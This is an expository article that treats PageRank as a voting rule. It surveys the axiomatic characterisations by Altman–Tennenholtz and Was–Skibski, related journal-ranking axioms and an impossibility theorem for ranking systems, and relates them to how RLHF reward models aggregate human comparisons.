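# Link-analysis ranking as a social choice rule for aggregating human feedback

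## From links and comparisons to a ranking

Link-analysis ranking methods order items by the connections among them rather than by their content. The best known is PageRank, which Sergey Brin and Lawrence Page developed for the Google search engine in the 1990s. It ranks a web page high when other high-ranking pages link to it. Social choice theory uses mathematics to study how to turn many people's preferences into one collective decision, mainly through voting rules. Because a link from one page to another works much like a vote, mathematicians can study PageRank as a voting rule, asking which principles it respects and who can manipulate it. The same questions also arise in AI development, where companies collect many human judgments of the form "this answer is better than that one" and have to combine them into a single standard for training a model.

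### Random walks and PageRank

A directed graph is a set of nodes connected by arrows, called edges. On the web, the nodes are pages and the edges are links. A random walk starts at some node, follows one of its outgoing edges at random, and does the same at every node it reaches. *PageRank and the Bradley-Terry model* (2024) gives the example of a PhD student who opens a journal in the library, picks one of its references at random, turns to the journal cited there, and repeats the process. The walk's stationary distribution is the share of time it spends at each node in the long run.

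A three-page example shows how this differs from counting links. Suppose A links to B and C, B links to C, and C links to A. The walk always goes from C to A, and A has no other incoming link, so A and C have equal shares of the visits. Half of the visits to A lead to B, and no other page links to B, so B has half of A's share. The shares add up to one, so A has 0.4, B has 0.2 and C has 0.4. A and B each have one incoming link, but A scores twice as high because its link comes from a page that the walk visits often and that links nowhere else.

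The plain walk fails on many real graphs. If a graph falls into two parts with no edge between them, a walk that starts in one part never reaches the other, and the shares depend on the starting point. Brin and Page avoided this in *The Anatomy of a Large-Scale Hypertextual Web Search Engine* (1998) by letting the walk restart. Their "random surfer" keeps clicking on links but occasionally gets bored and starts again at a random page. *Random Surfers on a Web Encyclopedia* (2015) points out that restarts also rule out walks that keep returning to the same pages in a fixed rhythm. *PageRank beyond the Web* (Gleich, 2014), a survey of applications from genetics to sports, says the restart distinguished PageRank from earlier random-walk scores and ensures that the scores always exist and are unique.

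Was and Skibski (2020), in *Axiomatic Characterization of PageRank*, write the score of a node v as follows, where out(u) is the number of edges that leave node u:

PR(v) = a × [sum of PR(u) / out(u) over all edges from u to v] + b(v)

Each node divides its score equally among its outgoing edges, and a fraction a of each share reaches the node at the other end. This decay factor, often called the "damping factor", lies between 0 and 1 and is commonly set to 0.85. It is the probability that the surfer follows a link instead of restarting. The starting weight b(v) is the score that node v has before any edges are counted, and it also determines how likely a restart is to land on v.

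To work an example by hand, add a fourth page D to the three above. D links to B, and no page links to D. Give every page a starting weight of 1 and set the decay factor to 0.85. The equation then yields four lines:

- D = 1
- B = 1 + 0.85 × (A/2 + D) = 1.85 + 0.425 A
- C = 1 + 0.85 × (A/2 + B) = 2.5725 + 0.78625 A
- A = 1 + 0.85 × C

Substituting the third line into the fourth gives A ≈ 9.61, and from there C ≈ 10.13 and B ≈ 5.93. Dividing each of the four scores by their total, 26.67, gives the share of time that a restarting surfer spends on each page: C 38.0%, A 36.0%, B 22.2% and D 3.75%. Was and Skibski also interpret the raw scores as average numbers of visits. If one surfer starts from each of the four pages and stops for good when bored, A receives 9.61 visits on average. The choice of scale does not affect the ranking. Brin and Page gave each page a starting weight of 0.15, which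 makes the scores add up to the number of pages (they mistakenly wrote that the sum is one).

To solve the equations for the web, one instead starts from a rough guess, computes the right-hand side for every node, feeds the results back in and repeats. Gleich shows that each round multiplies the error by at most the decay factor, so with a factor of 0.85 and scores that add up to one, fifty rounds bring the total error below 0.001. Brin and Page could already rank 26 million pages in a few hours on an ordinary workstation.

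The decay factor and the starting weight are both choices, and either can change the ranking. Lowering the decay factor in the four-page example to 0.2 moves B ahead of A, with 26.6% against 25.6%. Most walks are then so short that B's two incoming links outweigh A's single link from the top page. *PageRank and rank-reversal dependence on the damping factor* (2012) investigates such reversals in directed networks. The starting weight need not be spread equally. An operator can put it on a user's bookmarks, pages about one topic, or pages that somebody has checked and trusts, and the ranking then favours pages close to them.

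### Voting rules and their axioms

A social choice rule combines voters' preferences over a set of options into a collective result. The chapter *Aggregation* of a Stanford textbook on learning from human preferences distinguishes social welfare functions, which return a full ranking, from social choice functions, which return only a winner. PageRank is a social welfare function in this sense because it returns a full ranking.

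Sensible rules can disagree completely about the same votes. Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024), in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, give an example with 23 voters and three options, here called X, Y and Z:

| Number of voters | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | X | Y | Z |
| 4 | X | Z | Y |
| 9 | Y | Z | X |
| 4 | Z | X | Y |
| 2 | Z | Y | X |

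The Borda count gives an option two points for each first place and one for each second place. Z wins with 25 points, ahead of Y with 24 and X with 20. Instant runoff removes the option with the fewest first places, which is Z, and transfers its votes to those voters' next choices. X then beats Y by 12 to 11. Ranked pairs compares the options two at a time. Majorities prefer X to Y (12 to 11), Y to Z (13 to 10), and Z to X (15 to 8). These majorities form a cycle, so ranked pairs drops the narrowest, X over Y, and elects Y.

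To choose among rules, theorists compare the axioms they satisfy. An axiom is a precise property that a rule either has for every possible set of votes or lacks. Unanimity requires that if every voter prefers X to Y, the result puts X above Y. Anonymity requires that the result stay the same if two voters exchange ballots. Altman and Tennenholtz (2005), in *Ranking Systems*, describe two ways of working with axioms. A theorist can write down the properties a good rule should have and ask whether any rule has them all. Or she can start from a rule already in use and look for a short list of properties that only this rule satisfies in full. A proof that a list meets this condition is called a representation theorem, and Altman and Tennenholtz proved the first one for PageRank.

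The best-known result of the first sort is Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem of 1951. Arrow considered rules that turn any set of individual rankings of three or more options into a consistent collective ranking, respect unanimity, and decide between two options only by how voters rank those two. He proved that the only rule meeting all these conditions is a dictatorship, in which the result copies one fixed voter. Conitzer and colleagues draw the usual practical lesson that the last condition should be relaxed, so that the result for two options can depend partly on the others, as it does in the Borda count.

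### How comparisons train a model

Developers of language models use a simpler kind of vote. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a model produces two or more outputs for the same prompt, and a human annotator marks the best one. The developers then use many such comparisons to train a second model, the reward model, to give any output a numerical score. Finally, they adjust the language model to earn higher scores, usually with a penalty for departing too far from its original behavior. The annotators never see most of what the finished model will write, and they influence it only through the reward model.

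The Bradley–Terry model is the usual way to turn comparisons into scores. It gives each option i a positive strength w(i) and assumes that i beats j with probability w(i) / (w(i) + w(j)). An option of strength 3 should therefore beat one of strength 1 three times out of four. Reward models use the logarithm of the strength as the score, so the probability depends on the difference between two scores. Training looks for the scores that make the recorded choices most likely.

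If all annotators share one standard and make only random mistakes, fitting scores to their comparisons is ordinary statistics, and more data bring the scores closer to the truth. If they hold different standards, the same calculation becomes a voting rule. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) identify that rule in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, assuming unlimited comparisons and a reward model that can give each output any score. At the best fit, the model's predicted average win rate for each output against the others equals its actual average win rate, so an output with a higher win rate always gets a higher score. Ranking by average win rate is equivalent to ranking by Borda count, which gives an option one point for each rival that a voter ranks below it. Bradley–Terry training therefore produces the same ranking as the Borda count.

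If each of the 23 voters above compares every pair, the fitted strengths are about 0.37 for Z, 0.35 for Y and 0.28 for X. The model predicts that Z beats Y 51% of the time, although 13 of the 23 voters prefer Y. It also predicts that Y beats X 56% of the time, although 12 voters prefer X. No set of scores could match both majorities while keeping Z ahead of X, because scores rank the options in a single order and these majorities form a cycle. The last stage of training can then magnify a small lead. In the idealised case that Halpern and colleagues describe, the trained model produces an output with a probability proportional to its original probability times exp(β × reward), where β measures how strongly the developers push for high reward. At β = 50, if the outputs corresponding to Z and Y started out equally likely, Z's output becomes about 18 times as likely as Y's.

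Small decisions about data handling can also change the voting rule. Halpern and colleagues note that many developers first reduce the annotators' answers on each pair to a single majority label. This turns the procedure into the Copeland rule, which ranks options by the number of majority contests they win. For the 23 voters, this rule produces a three-way tie.

### The case for social choice in alignment

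Alignment is the effort to make AI systems act in accordance with human intentions and values. In a position paper that grew out of a December 2023 workshop in Berkeley, Conitzer and colleagues argue that anyone who trains on feedback from diverse people is already making a collective choice, and should make it deliberately. Someone decides who gives feedback, in what form, and how to combine it. They expect deliberate methods to produce systems that are fairer, more widely accepted, and more accurate on matters of fact, since a varied group is less likely to overlook something. They anticipate the objection that conflicting feedback will produce inconsistent behaviour, and reply that social choice theory has studied majority cycles and similar puzzles for decades.

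The strength of this argument depends on why annotators disagree. Halpern and colleagues acknowledge that treating disagreement as noise has worked well on tasks where people mostly agree. Where judgments differ with culture or values, there may be no single correct score, and the training objective determines how the disagreement is resolved even though no one chose that method. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) takes the same view.

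The survey by Halpern and colleagues, published in June 2026, proves that standard methods break basic axioms, which the earlier position paper could only suggest. One of these axioms is unanimity, which requires that if every annotator prefers one output to another, the preferred output ranks higher. Every standard voting rule satisfies it. A real reward model, however, computes all scores from one shared set of parameters, which lets it score outputs that no annotator has seen but prevents it from setting each score independently. In a simple version, where the score is a weighted sum of fixed features, the fitted model can reverse a unanimous preference because the parameters that best fit all the comparisons together may rank that pair wrongly.

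The same survey warns against applying voting theory to language models unchanged. An election has a short list of candidates, but a language model can produce an effectively unlimited number of outputs, and the feedback covers very few of them. The trained model's behaviour is also what matters in the end, and a reward model with good properties does not guarantee that the trained model will share them.

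### Voters inside the graph and voters outside it

The PageRank equation applies to any directed graph, whatever the edges represent. Which voting rule it implements depends on who the voters are.

In a peer graph, such as the web, the nodes that vote are also the things ranked. Altman and Tennenholtz treat each page as a voter who prefers the pages it links to over all the others, and they stress how unusual this is, since classical social choice keeps voters and options separate. A link from one page to a second therefore also affects how much the second page's own links should count. Voters in a peer graph do not have equal weight, and the four-page example shows how large the difference can be. If C and D exchange ballots, so that C links to B and D links to A, A's score falls from 9.61 to 1.85 and B moves ahead of it, even though the set of ballots is the same. PageRank on a peer graph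 violates anonymity by design, because it was meant to give more weight to links from important pages.

In a comparison graph, the nodes are options, not voters. Each edge runs from the loser of a comparison to the winner, and its weight is the number of votes for the winner. Of the 23 voters, 15 prefer Z to X and 8 prefer X to Z, so an edge of weight 15 runs from X to Z and one of weight 8 runs back. An outgoing edge therefore records a defeat rather than an endorsement. If two voters exchange ballots, the weights don't change, so any rule that uses only the graph is anonymous. Answers from a language model form a comparison graph when annotators compare them. *Voting with the Graph* (2025) applies several ranking methods, including a random walk, to comparisons made by AI models instead of humans.

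A random walk makes sense on both kinds of graph, for different reasons. On a peer graph, the walk passes trust along links, and a recommendation from a respected source counts for more. On a comparison graph, it tends to move from losers to winners, and an option gains more from beating a strong rival than a weak one. *Rank Centrality* (Negahban, Oh and Shah, 2012) introduces a walk designed for comparison graphs, with a different transition rule from PageRank's.

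Web links and comparisons also differ in how they can be manipulated. The owner of a web page can change its links or set up new pages that link to it. In a comparison graph, annotators decide which answers lose to which, so anyone who wants to change the ranking has to influence the annotators or change the set of answers they compare. Some AI evaluations mix the two situations by having models judge one another's outputs and then ranking the models, so the judges are also nodes in the graph, as web pages are.

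A tennis player who loses a match has not voted for the opponent, so a network of matches is not a peer graph, although it looks like one because the players take part in their own matches. Several researchers have nevertheless run PageRank on such a network, with an edge from the loser of each match to the winner, to find the best player in history. Was and Skibski consider PageRank the wrong tool for that job. They argue from an axiom that PageRank satisfies, without checking any results.

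## The axioms that single out PageRank

Was and Skibski proved that PageRank is the only scoring rule that satisfies six particular axioms, so they can judge its use in tennis without checking any results. Anyone who finds one of the six unsuitable for a given network has a reason to reject PageRank there. Altman and Tennenholtz proved a similar theorem in 2005, with five axioms and a simpler version of the rule. Both theorems concern peer graphs, so each axiom is in effect an assumption about voters.

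### Five axioms about order

Altman and Tennenholtz study the plain random walk, without restarts. They allow only strongly connected graphs, in which a path leads from every node to every other, so that the walk has a unique stationary distribution. Because they wanted to describe a numerical procedure without arithmetic, their axioms refer to the order of the nodes and never to their scores. The three-page graph from the previous section (A to B and C, B to C, C to A) is strongly connected, with A and C tied at 0.4 and B at 0.2.

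*Isomorphism* requires that the names of the pages not affect the ranking. If two pages link only to each other, exchanging their names produces the same graph, so the two must tie. For voters, this is a weak form of equal treatment, because renaming moves a page's incoming and outgoing links together. The axiom does not cover two voters of different standing who exchange ballots, so PageRank can satisfy it while violating anonymity.

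Under *self edge*, a page that adds a link to itself must rank strictly above every page it previously tied with or beat, and the order of the other pages must not change. If C adds such a link in the three-page graph, the shares become 4/7 for C, 2/7 for A and 1/7 for B. C has broken its tie with A, and A still has twice B's share. Few people would want this property in an election, since it rewards a voter for supporting herself. For graphs that cannot contain self-links, Altman and Tennenholtz suggest having the page link to a new page whose only link points back.

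*Vote by committee* allows a page to vote through intermediaries. Suppose A replaces its links to B and C with links to two new pages, P and Q, each of which links to B and C. The axiom requires the order of A, B and C to stay the same. This is reasonable if P and Q are delegates who only carry out A's wishes, but less so if links express trust, because the axiom gives a recommendation that has passed through many intermediaries the same weight as a direct one.

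Under *collapsing*, merging two pages with the same outgoing links must not change the order of all the other pages. If G links to D, H links to E, and D and E both link only to F, the merged page receives the links from G and H and links to F. The axiom applies only if D and E have no incoming links from the same page and do not link to each other or to themselves. Altman and Tennenholtz allow at most one link from any page to another, so if G linked to both D and E, the merger would turn two of G's links into one and shift G's support towards the other pages it links to. Two citizens who agree have two votes between them in an ordinary election, but under collapsing only the support behind them counts, regardless of their number.

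*Proxy* concerns removing an intermediate page. Suppose P and Q tie, each links only to X, and X links to Y and Z. Deleting X and linking P to Y and Q to Z must not change the order of the remaining pages. The axiom assumes that X passes on all the support it receives and divides it equally, so Y and Z receive the same amounts directly from P and Q as they did through X.

### Reducing a graph to two nodes

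Altman and Tennenholtz first confirm that the random walk satisfies all five axioms. For each change to the graph, they write down the new scores and check that these solve the walk's equations. Showing that no other rule qualifies is harder. They take an arbitrary graph and two of its nodes, then simplify the graph without changing the order of those two until the axioms alone determine which ranks higher.

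The axioms provide three tools for this purpose:

- One can delete a node that has a single incoming and a single outgoing link, and put a direct link in its place.
- One can delete a node with several outgoing links if the pages that link to it link nowhere else and fall into groups of equal rank, each with one member for every outgoing link. Each member of a group then links directly to a different one of the deleted node's targets.
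- One can copy all the pages that a node links to, each the same number of times and with the same outgoing links as the original. The order of the remaining pages does not change.

The procedure first places a new node in the middle of every link. It then selects an original node other than the two being compared and copies the in-between nodes that lead to it until they divide evenly among its outgoing links. It deletes the selected node and connects each group of in-between nodes to the target of one of those links. It repeats this until only the two compared nodes and some in-between nodes remain. Four numbers completely describe the resulting graph: the number of routes from the first node to the second, from the second to the first, and from each node back to itself.

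To compare A with B in the three-page graph, we delete C. The links from A to C and from C to A combine into a link from A to itself, and the link from B to C becomes a link from B to A. The link from A to B stays. A and B now link to each other, but only A links to itself. Adding a link from B to itself makes the graph symmetrical, so by isomorphism the two must tie. If B had already tied with A or beaten it, the self edge axiom would now put B strictly ahead. B must therefore have ranked below A.

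To compare A with C, we delete B. Two routes then lead from A to C and only one from C to A. Copying C's route gives two in each direction, so the pages tie. Both answers agree with the shares of 0.4, 0.2 and 0.4, although we never calculated the shares to get them. Any rule that satisfies the five axioms must give the same answers, so only one such rule can exist.

### A rule without restarts

This theorem does not cover the full PageRank that Brin and Page described. It applies only to strongly connected graphs, and neither the web nor the four-page example, where no page links to D, is strongly connected. It also leaves out the decay factor and the starting weights. Altman, whose doctoral thesis *The Axiomatic Approach to Ranking Systems* (2007) includes the same result, says that the axioms imply an "idealized version" of PageRank. Was and Skibski call this rule Katz prestige and treat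 it as a simplified relative of PageRank.

PageRank with a decay factor breaks three of the five axioms. Suppose Y and Z tie because each has one link from a voter, and the two voters have equal scores. If a new page with no starting weight is placed between Y and its voter, then at a decay factor of 0.85 the new page receives 85% of the voter's score and passes on 85% of that. Y now gets about 72% of the voter's score and falls behind Z, which still gets 85%. The vote-by-committee and proxy axioms both fail for this reason.

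The self-edge axiom fails for a different reason. In the plain walk, a self-link lowers every other page's score by the same proportion relative to the page that added it, so their order doesn't change. When pages also have starting weights, those that depend most on the self-linking page lose the most, and their order can change. Isomorphism still holds, and so does collapsing if the merged page keeps both starting weights.

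Whether these failures count against PageRank depends on what a chain of links means. If links represent trust, some loss at each step makes sense, since people usually have less confidence in a friend of a friend than in a friend. If links represent delegated votes, the decay factor penalises voters for using delegates.

### Six axioms about scores

Was and Skibski's theorem covers PageRank with both a decay factor and starting weights. It applies to every directed graph, including those with several links from one page to another. Their axioms concern the scores themselves, which is more demanding than preserving an order. For each axiom, the table also gives a rule that breaks it but satisfies the other five.

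| Axiom | Change to the graph | What must stay the same | Rule that breaks only this axiom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Node deletion | Remove a page that has no links in or out | The score of every other page | PageRank with a decay factor that falls as the total starting weight rises |
| Edge deletion | Remove one of a page's outgoing links | The score of every page that no path from that page reaches | PageRank, except that pages without outgoing links count their incoming support twice |
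| Edge multiplication | Copy all of a page's outgoing links the same number of times | Every score | PageRank calculated as if each page had one extra link leading nowhere |
| Edge swap | Two pages with equal scores and equally many outgoing links exchange the targets of one link each | Every score | Each page divides its starting weight, instead of its score, among its links |
| Node redirect | Merge two pages with identical outgoing links and add up their starting weights | The score of every other page, and the combined score of the two | Each page divides one vote among its links |
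| Baseline | None | A page with no links scores exactly its starting weight | PageRank multiplied by two |

A rule satisfies all six axioms if and only if it follows the PageRank equation from the previous section, for some decay factor a that is at least 0 and less than 1.

*Node deletion* means that a page that supports no other page and has no supporters does not affect the other pages' scores. This is hard to object to, but it holds only for raw scores. If scores had to add up to one, adding an isolated page would lower every other page's score.

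*Edge deletion* limits whom a voter can affect. In the four-page example no page links to D, so D's score stays at 1 however the other pages change their links, unless one of them links to D. Together with node deletion, the axiom implies that a page's score depends only on the pages that have a path to it, and the same holds when the nodes are human values. A page can still lower the rank of a page it has no path to by supporting that page's rivals, but it cannot lower that page's score.

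*Edge multiplication* gives each voter a fixed amount of influence. A page that repeats all its links a thousand times does not help the pages it links to. Was and Skibski consider this protection fundamental to PageRank because pages can create links freely. The axiom suits voters who choose their own links. It is a poor fit for tennis, where each link records a defeat. Altman points out that a page fully controls its links, whereas a player does not control who wins a match. Even on the web, the axiom protects only against repeating every link the same number of times. In the four-page graph, A gives half of its support to B and half to C. Tripling both links changes nothing, but tripling only the link to C raises C's share to three quarters.

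This axiom also separates PageRank from eigenvector centrality and Katz centrality, two of the measures most closely related to it. Under both, a link carries the voter's full score no matter how many other links the voter has. These measures satisfy the other five axioms on the graphs where they are defined. Was and Skibski recommend undivided support for processes that spread along all links at once, such as an infection or a piece of news, and divided support for processes that follow one link at a time, such as a reader looking up references. Voting can use either kind of support. In approval voting, for example, a voter can support five candidates and give each a full vote.

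*Edge swap* makes the weight of a vote depend on only two facts, the voter's score and the number of links the voter has. When C and D exchanged ballots in the four-page example, A's score fell sharply because C's score was about ten times D's. If their scores had been equal, nothing would have changed. PageRank thus preserves anonymity among voters of equal standing. But it reduces standing to a single quantity, so a page that owes its score to links from medical sites has just as much influence when it recommends a page about tax law. Edge swap is therefore probably the most questionable of the six axioms when voters are competent in different fields.

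*Node redirect* implies that a voter gains nothing by splitting into identical copies, provided the copies share the voter's original starting weight. Suppose D in the four-page example becomes two pages, each linking to B. If the copies share D's starting weight of 1, B receives the same support as before and every other score stays the same. But if each copy gets a starting weight of 1, B's score rises from 5.93 to 7.57, so the axiom offers no protection against splitting where new pages automatically receive their own starting weight.

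Node redirect also conflicts with the principle of one voter, one vote. The rule in the table that breaks only this axiom gives every page one vote and divides it equally among the pages it links to. This is closer to an ordinary election than PageRank is, but it gives two copies of a page twice the influence of one. A designer who wants equal votes needs another way to ensure that each voter is a separate person.

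*Baseline* fixes the scale of the scores and has no effect on the ranking.

### How the axioms produce the formula

None of the axioms states that a page divides its score equally among its links. Was and Skibski derive this property from the axioms, starting with very small graphs.

Two isolated pages with starting weights x and y have no outgoing links, so their lists of links are identical and node redirect applies. The merged page has weight x + y, and its score must equal the sum of the two original scores. Since scores cannot be negative, this holds for all weights only if the score is proportional to the weight, and the baseline axiom makes the score equal to the weight.

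Next, let a page of weight x link to a page of weight zero. A similar argument shows that the second page's score is a × x, where the constant a is the decay factor. To prove that a is less than 1, Was and Skibski take a page of weight 1 that links only to itself and call its score y. Edge swap and the other axioms imply that y = 1 + a × y, which has no non-negative solution if a is 1 or more.

The division by the number of outgoing links appears when a page of weight x links to k pages of weight zero. Node redirect lets us split the page into k copies, each with weight x/k and the same k links, without changing the scores of the pages they link to. The copies have equal scores and equally many links, so edge swap lets them exchange targets until the first copy has k links to the first target, the second has k links to the second, and so on. Edge multiplication then lets us replace each copy's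 k links with one. Each target now has a single supporter of weight x/k, so its score is a × x/k.

The proof extends to larger graphs without cycles by working forward from the pages that have no incoming links. To handle a cycle, Was and Skibski choose a page on it and move its outgoing links to a new page, whose starting weight equals the chosen page's PageRank. This breaks the cycle, and edge swap guarantees the original scores stay the same.

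The derivation makes it easier to see what someone who dislikes equal division would have to give up. The step that produces equal division uses only node redirect, edge swap, edge multiplication and the results for smaller graphs.

### Journals as voters

Economists had characterised a close relative of PageRank shortly before, to rank academic journals by their citations. A citation acts as one journal's vote for another, so a citation network is also a peer graph. Palacios-Huerta and Volij (2004), in *The measurement of intellectual influence*, showed that four axioms determine a unique ranking method, the invariant method. It divides a journal's Katz prestige, the score from the plain walk, by the number of articles the journal has published.

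*Invariance to reference intensity* is edge multiplication applied to all journals at once. A journal does not gain influence just because its articles have longer reference lists.

*Weak homogeneity* applies when there are only two journals, with equally many articles and references. If the second cites the first 30 times and the first cites the second 10 times, the first must score three times as high. PageRank violates this axiom because starting weights pull the scores together. If the journals have equal starting weights and 100 references each, including those to themselves, the first scores only about 2.1 times as high with a decay factor of 0.85.

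*Weak consistency* plays a similar role to vote by committee and proxy. It applies when all journals have equally many articles and references. It requires that removing a journal, and redirecting the citations it received to the journals it cited in the same proportions, leaves the other journals' scores unchanged. In an example from Was and Skibski, journal B cites A six times, and A cites C twice and D once. When A is removed, B cites C four more times and D two more times. PageRank violates this axiom too, because under PageRank A passes on only part of the score it receives.

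*Invariance to splitting of journals* requires that if journals split into identical copies, each copy score as high as the original did. Under Katz prestige and PageRank, the copies share the original's score. Which convention is right depends on the purpose. The invariant method measures influence per article, which stays the same when a journal is divided in two, while PageRank measures a node's total influence, which shrinks when part of the node becomes a separate one.

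Two of these axioms involve explicit ratios, whereas Altman and Tennenholtz deliberately avoided numbers. Numerical axioms can determine how much better one journal is than another, but only a user who believes the ratios are meaningful can accept them. It is easier to accept that a journal should rank higher because it gets more citations from its only rival than to accept that it is exactly three times as important. Despite this difference, all three theorems include some principle about merging or splitting voters with identical links.

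### What a representation theorem justifies

Altman and Tennenholtz describe representation theorems as the formal tool for justifying decision rules. They compare their result with Leonard Savage's theorem in decision theory, which shows that a person whose choices meet certain conditions can be regarded as maximising expected utility. In both cases, anyone who accepts every axiom for a particular use is committed to the rule, so anyone who rejects the rule has to reject at least one axiom. This kind of justification is more informative than a rule's popularity or its success on another kind of network. Was and Skibski do not regard choosing a rule on those grounds as a sound scientific approach.

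Such a theorem does not show that the axioms are desirable, since the properties that identify an existing rule may include its faults. With the self edge axiom, for example, one can agree that PageRank rewards self-links, and use that fact in a proof, without believing that a good ranking should reward them.

Nor does a list of axioms contain everything that follows from choosing the rule. Slutzki and Volij (2002), in *Scoring of Web Pages and Tournaments*, characterise the plain-walk rule with a different list, for graphs without self-links. They use invariance to reference intensity and two other axioms:

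- Uniformity requires a tie when all pages have the same number of incoming links and the same number of outgoing links.
- Weak additivity starts from such a graph and a rule that scores its pages in proportion to their incoming links. If pairs of pages then add equal numbers of links to each other, the scores must remain proportional to incoming links.

The rule these conditions determine also has the properties that Altman and Tennenholtz identified, even though the conditions look harmless and none involves committees or proxies. A user who accepts Slutzki and Volij's axioms but objects to giving indirect recommendations full force still has a reason to reject the rule.

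Serrano (2004), in *The Measurement of Intellectual Influence*, raises an objection of this type by identifying a further property that the invariant method violates. No other method satisfies Palacios-Huerta and Volij's axioms, so no method can satisfy both those axioms and the further property. Serrano also questions whether the axioms remain appealing once one distinguishes between types of citation. An article may cite another to refute it, and that citation should not count as a vote for the cited article. The axioms take the graph as given, so they cannot correct for links that do not express support.

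The edge multiplication and node redirect axioms rule out two ways of manipulating PageRank, but Was and Skibski note that a page may still raise its own score by changing its links.

Finally, their theorem identifies a family of rules, and the user still has to choose among them. The axioms require a decay factor below 1 but don't fix its value, and they take the starting weights as given. In the four-page example, decay factors of 0.85 and 0.2 produce conflicting rankings, but both rules satisfy all six axioms, so any reason to prefer one must come from outside the axioms.

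## Why no ranking system is both transitive and independent

Besides characterising PageRank, Altman and Tennenholtz proved in *On the Axiomatic Foundations of Ranking Systems* that no rule for peer graphs can have both of two properties that seem modest. The first is that a page with better voters ranks higher, and the second is that the order of two pages depends only on how their voters rank. The journal version, *Axiomatic Foundations for Ranking Systems* (2008), adds a way to avoid the conflict by weakening one of the two.

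### Transitivity and ranked independence

Altman and Tennenholtz define a "ranking system" as a rule that ranks the nodes of every directed graph, with ties allowed. A page's voters are the pages that link to it.

Under *strong transitivity*, page w must rank at least as high as page v if each voter of v can be paired with a different voter of w that ranks at least as high. If some voter of w also ranks strictly higher than its partner, or has no partner, then w must rank strictly above v. For example, if U links to V and V links to W, then V must rank above U, because U has no voters. W must rank above V, because W's voter, V, ranks above V's voter, U.

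PageRank violates this axiom because a voter with more outgoing links passes less score to each page than an equally ranked voter with fewer. *Weak transitivity* therefore applies the same condition only when paired voters have the same number of outgoing links. PageRank satisfies this version if all pages have the same starting weight, since a voter ranked at least as high as its partner then passes on at least as much score. With unequal starting weights, a page can outrank another that has better voters.

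Altman and Tennenholtz define *ranked independence of irrelevant alternatives* in terms of comparison profiles. A comparison profile describes the voters of two pages by two lists of numbers, which record only who ranks above whom. The lists (1, 1) and (2), for example, describe a page with two equally ranked voters and a page with one voter who outranks them both. The axiom requires the same verdict for every two pages that fit a given profile, in every graph. In this example, a designer may choose whether the one strong vote beats the two weaker ones, loses to them or ties with them.

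Some rules satisfy one axiom without the other. Approval voting, which ranks pages by their number of incoming links, satisfies ranked independence because the lengths of the two lists determine the order. It violates transitivity because it leaves V and W tied in the example above. An earlier rule proposed by Tennenholtz satisfies strong transitivity by starting from the approval voting order and refining it until the axiom holds.

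### A clash on four pages

Two graphs with four pages each are enough to show that strong transitivity and ranked independence conflict. Only the voters of page N differ between them:

| Page | Voters in graph 1 | Voters in graph 2 |
|---|---|---|
| K | M, N | M, N |
| L | M, N | M, N |
| M | K, L | K, L |
| N | none | K, L, M |

In graph 1, N has no voters, so transitivity puts it below the other three. K and L have the same voters, M and N, so they must tie. M's voters are K and L. Suppose K ranked at least as high as M. We could then pair K's voter M with M's voter K, which ranks at least as high, and K's voter N with M's voter L, which ranks strictly higher. Transitivity would then put M strictly above K, which contradicts the assumption. So M ranks above K, and the order from the top is M, then K and L tied, then N.

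In graph 2, N has both of M's voters and one more, so N ranks above M. N also ranks above K. If it didn't, we could pair K's voter N with N's voter K, and pair M, which votes for both, with itself. N would have a voter left over, so it would have to rank above K, a contradiction. K ranks above M. If it didn't, we could pair M's voter K with K's voter M, and M's voter L with K's voter N, which ranks strictly higher than L. K would then have to rank strictly above M, again a contradiction. The order from the top is N, then K and L, then M.

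In both graphs, K has one voter at the top and one at the bottom, while M's two voters tie in the middle, so the profile is (1, 3) for K against (2, 2) for M. Ranked independence therefore requires K and M to be ranked in the same order in both graphs. But transitivity puts M above K in graph 1 and below K in graph 2, so no ranking system can satisfy both axioms.

Adding a fifth page extends the proof to weak transitivity. Let K and L also link to a new page W in graph 1, and let K, L and N link to it in graph 2. Every page except W now has two outgoing links in graph 1 and three in graph 2, so paired voters always have the same number. W links to no page, so the rest of the argument stays the same.

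### The axiom that PageRank gives up

Since PageRank with equal starting weights satisfies weak transitivity, it must violate ranked independence. With a decay factor of 0.85 and starting weights of 1, the five-page graphs give these scores:

| Page | Score in graph 1 | Score in graph 2 |
|---|---|---|
| K and L | 2.90 | 2.60 |
| M | 3.46 | 2.47 |
| N | 1.00 | 3.17 |

In graph 1, the scores of K's voters add up to 4.46 and those of M's voters to 5.79. In graph 2, the totals are 5.65 and 5.20. The voters rank in the same order in both graphs, but the gaps between their scores differ. Because PageRank adds up scores, this reverses which total is larger. A different decay factor would not prevent the reversal, because weak transitivity fixes the order of K and M in both graphs for every decay factor above zero.

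Whether this counts against PageRank depends on what its scores mean. If they measure trust, it matters how much more trust one voter deserves than another, and there is little reason to want ranked independence. If the scores only serve to produce an order, the result for K and M depends on gaps between scores that have no meaning of their own. Altman and Tennenholtz conclude that anyone who insists on transitivity must either calculate with numbers or use axioms that relate whole graphs to one another, as their own five axioms for PageRank do.

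### Narrower classes of graph

A rule for a particular network need not handle every possible graph, so Altman and Tennenholtz checked whether restricting the graphs removes the conflict. Limiting them to three pages removes it. The profile (1, 3) against (2, 2) cannot occur in a graph that small, and Tennenholtz's refinement rule satisfies both axioms there. The other restrictions they examined do not remove the conflict.

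The theorem still holds for strongly connected graphs, the class on which the plain random walk was characterised. The proof adds a page with links to and from every other page.

The impossibility also holds if every page links to exactly one other, though the proof needs different graphs. Suppose two pages without voters link to R, and R and S link to each other. Weak transitivity ranks R above S. By ranked independence, a page with three voters must then always rank above a page whose only voter outranks all three, if the three are in the same order as R's voters are here. A second graph fixes the order of two pages with two voters each. In a third graph, no ranking satisfies both of these constraints and weak transitivity.

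The graphs in this last proof are also bipartite, meaning their pages form two groups and each page links only to pages in the other group. Markets where buyers and sellers rate each other have this structure, so the theorem also applies to them.

### Allowing more ties

The two axioms become compatible if transitivity requires fewer strict preferences. *Strong quasi-transitivity* keeps the rule that w ranks at least as high as v when each voter of v has a partner among w's voters that ranks at least as high. It requires w to rank strictly higher only if v has voters and each of them ranks strictly below its partner. Having one better voter or one additional voter is no longer enough.

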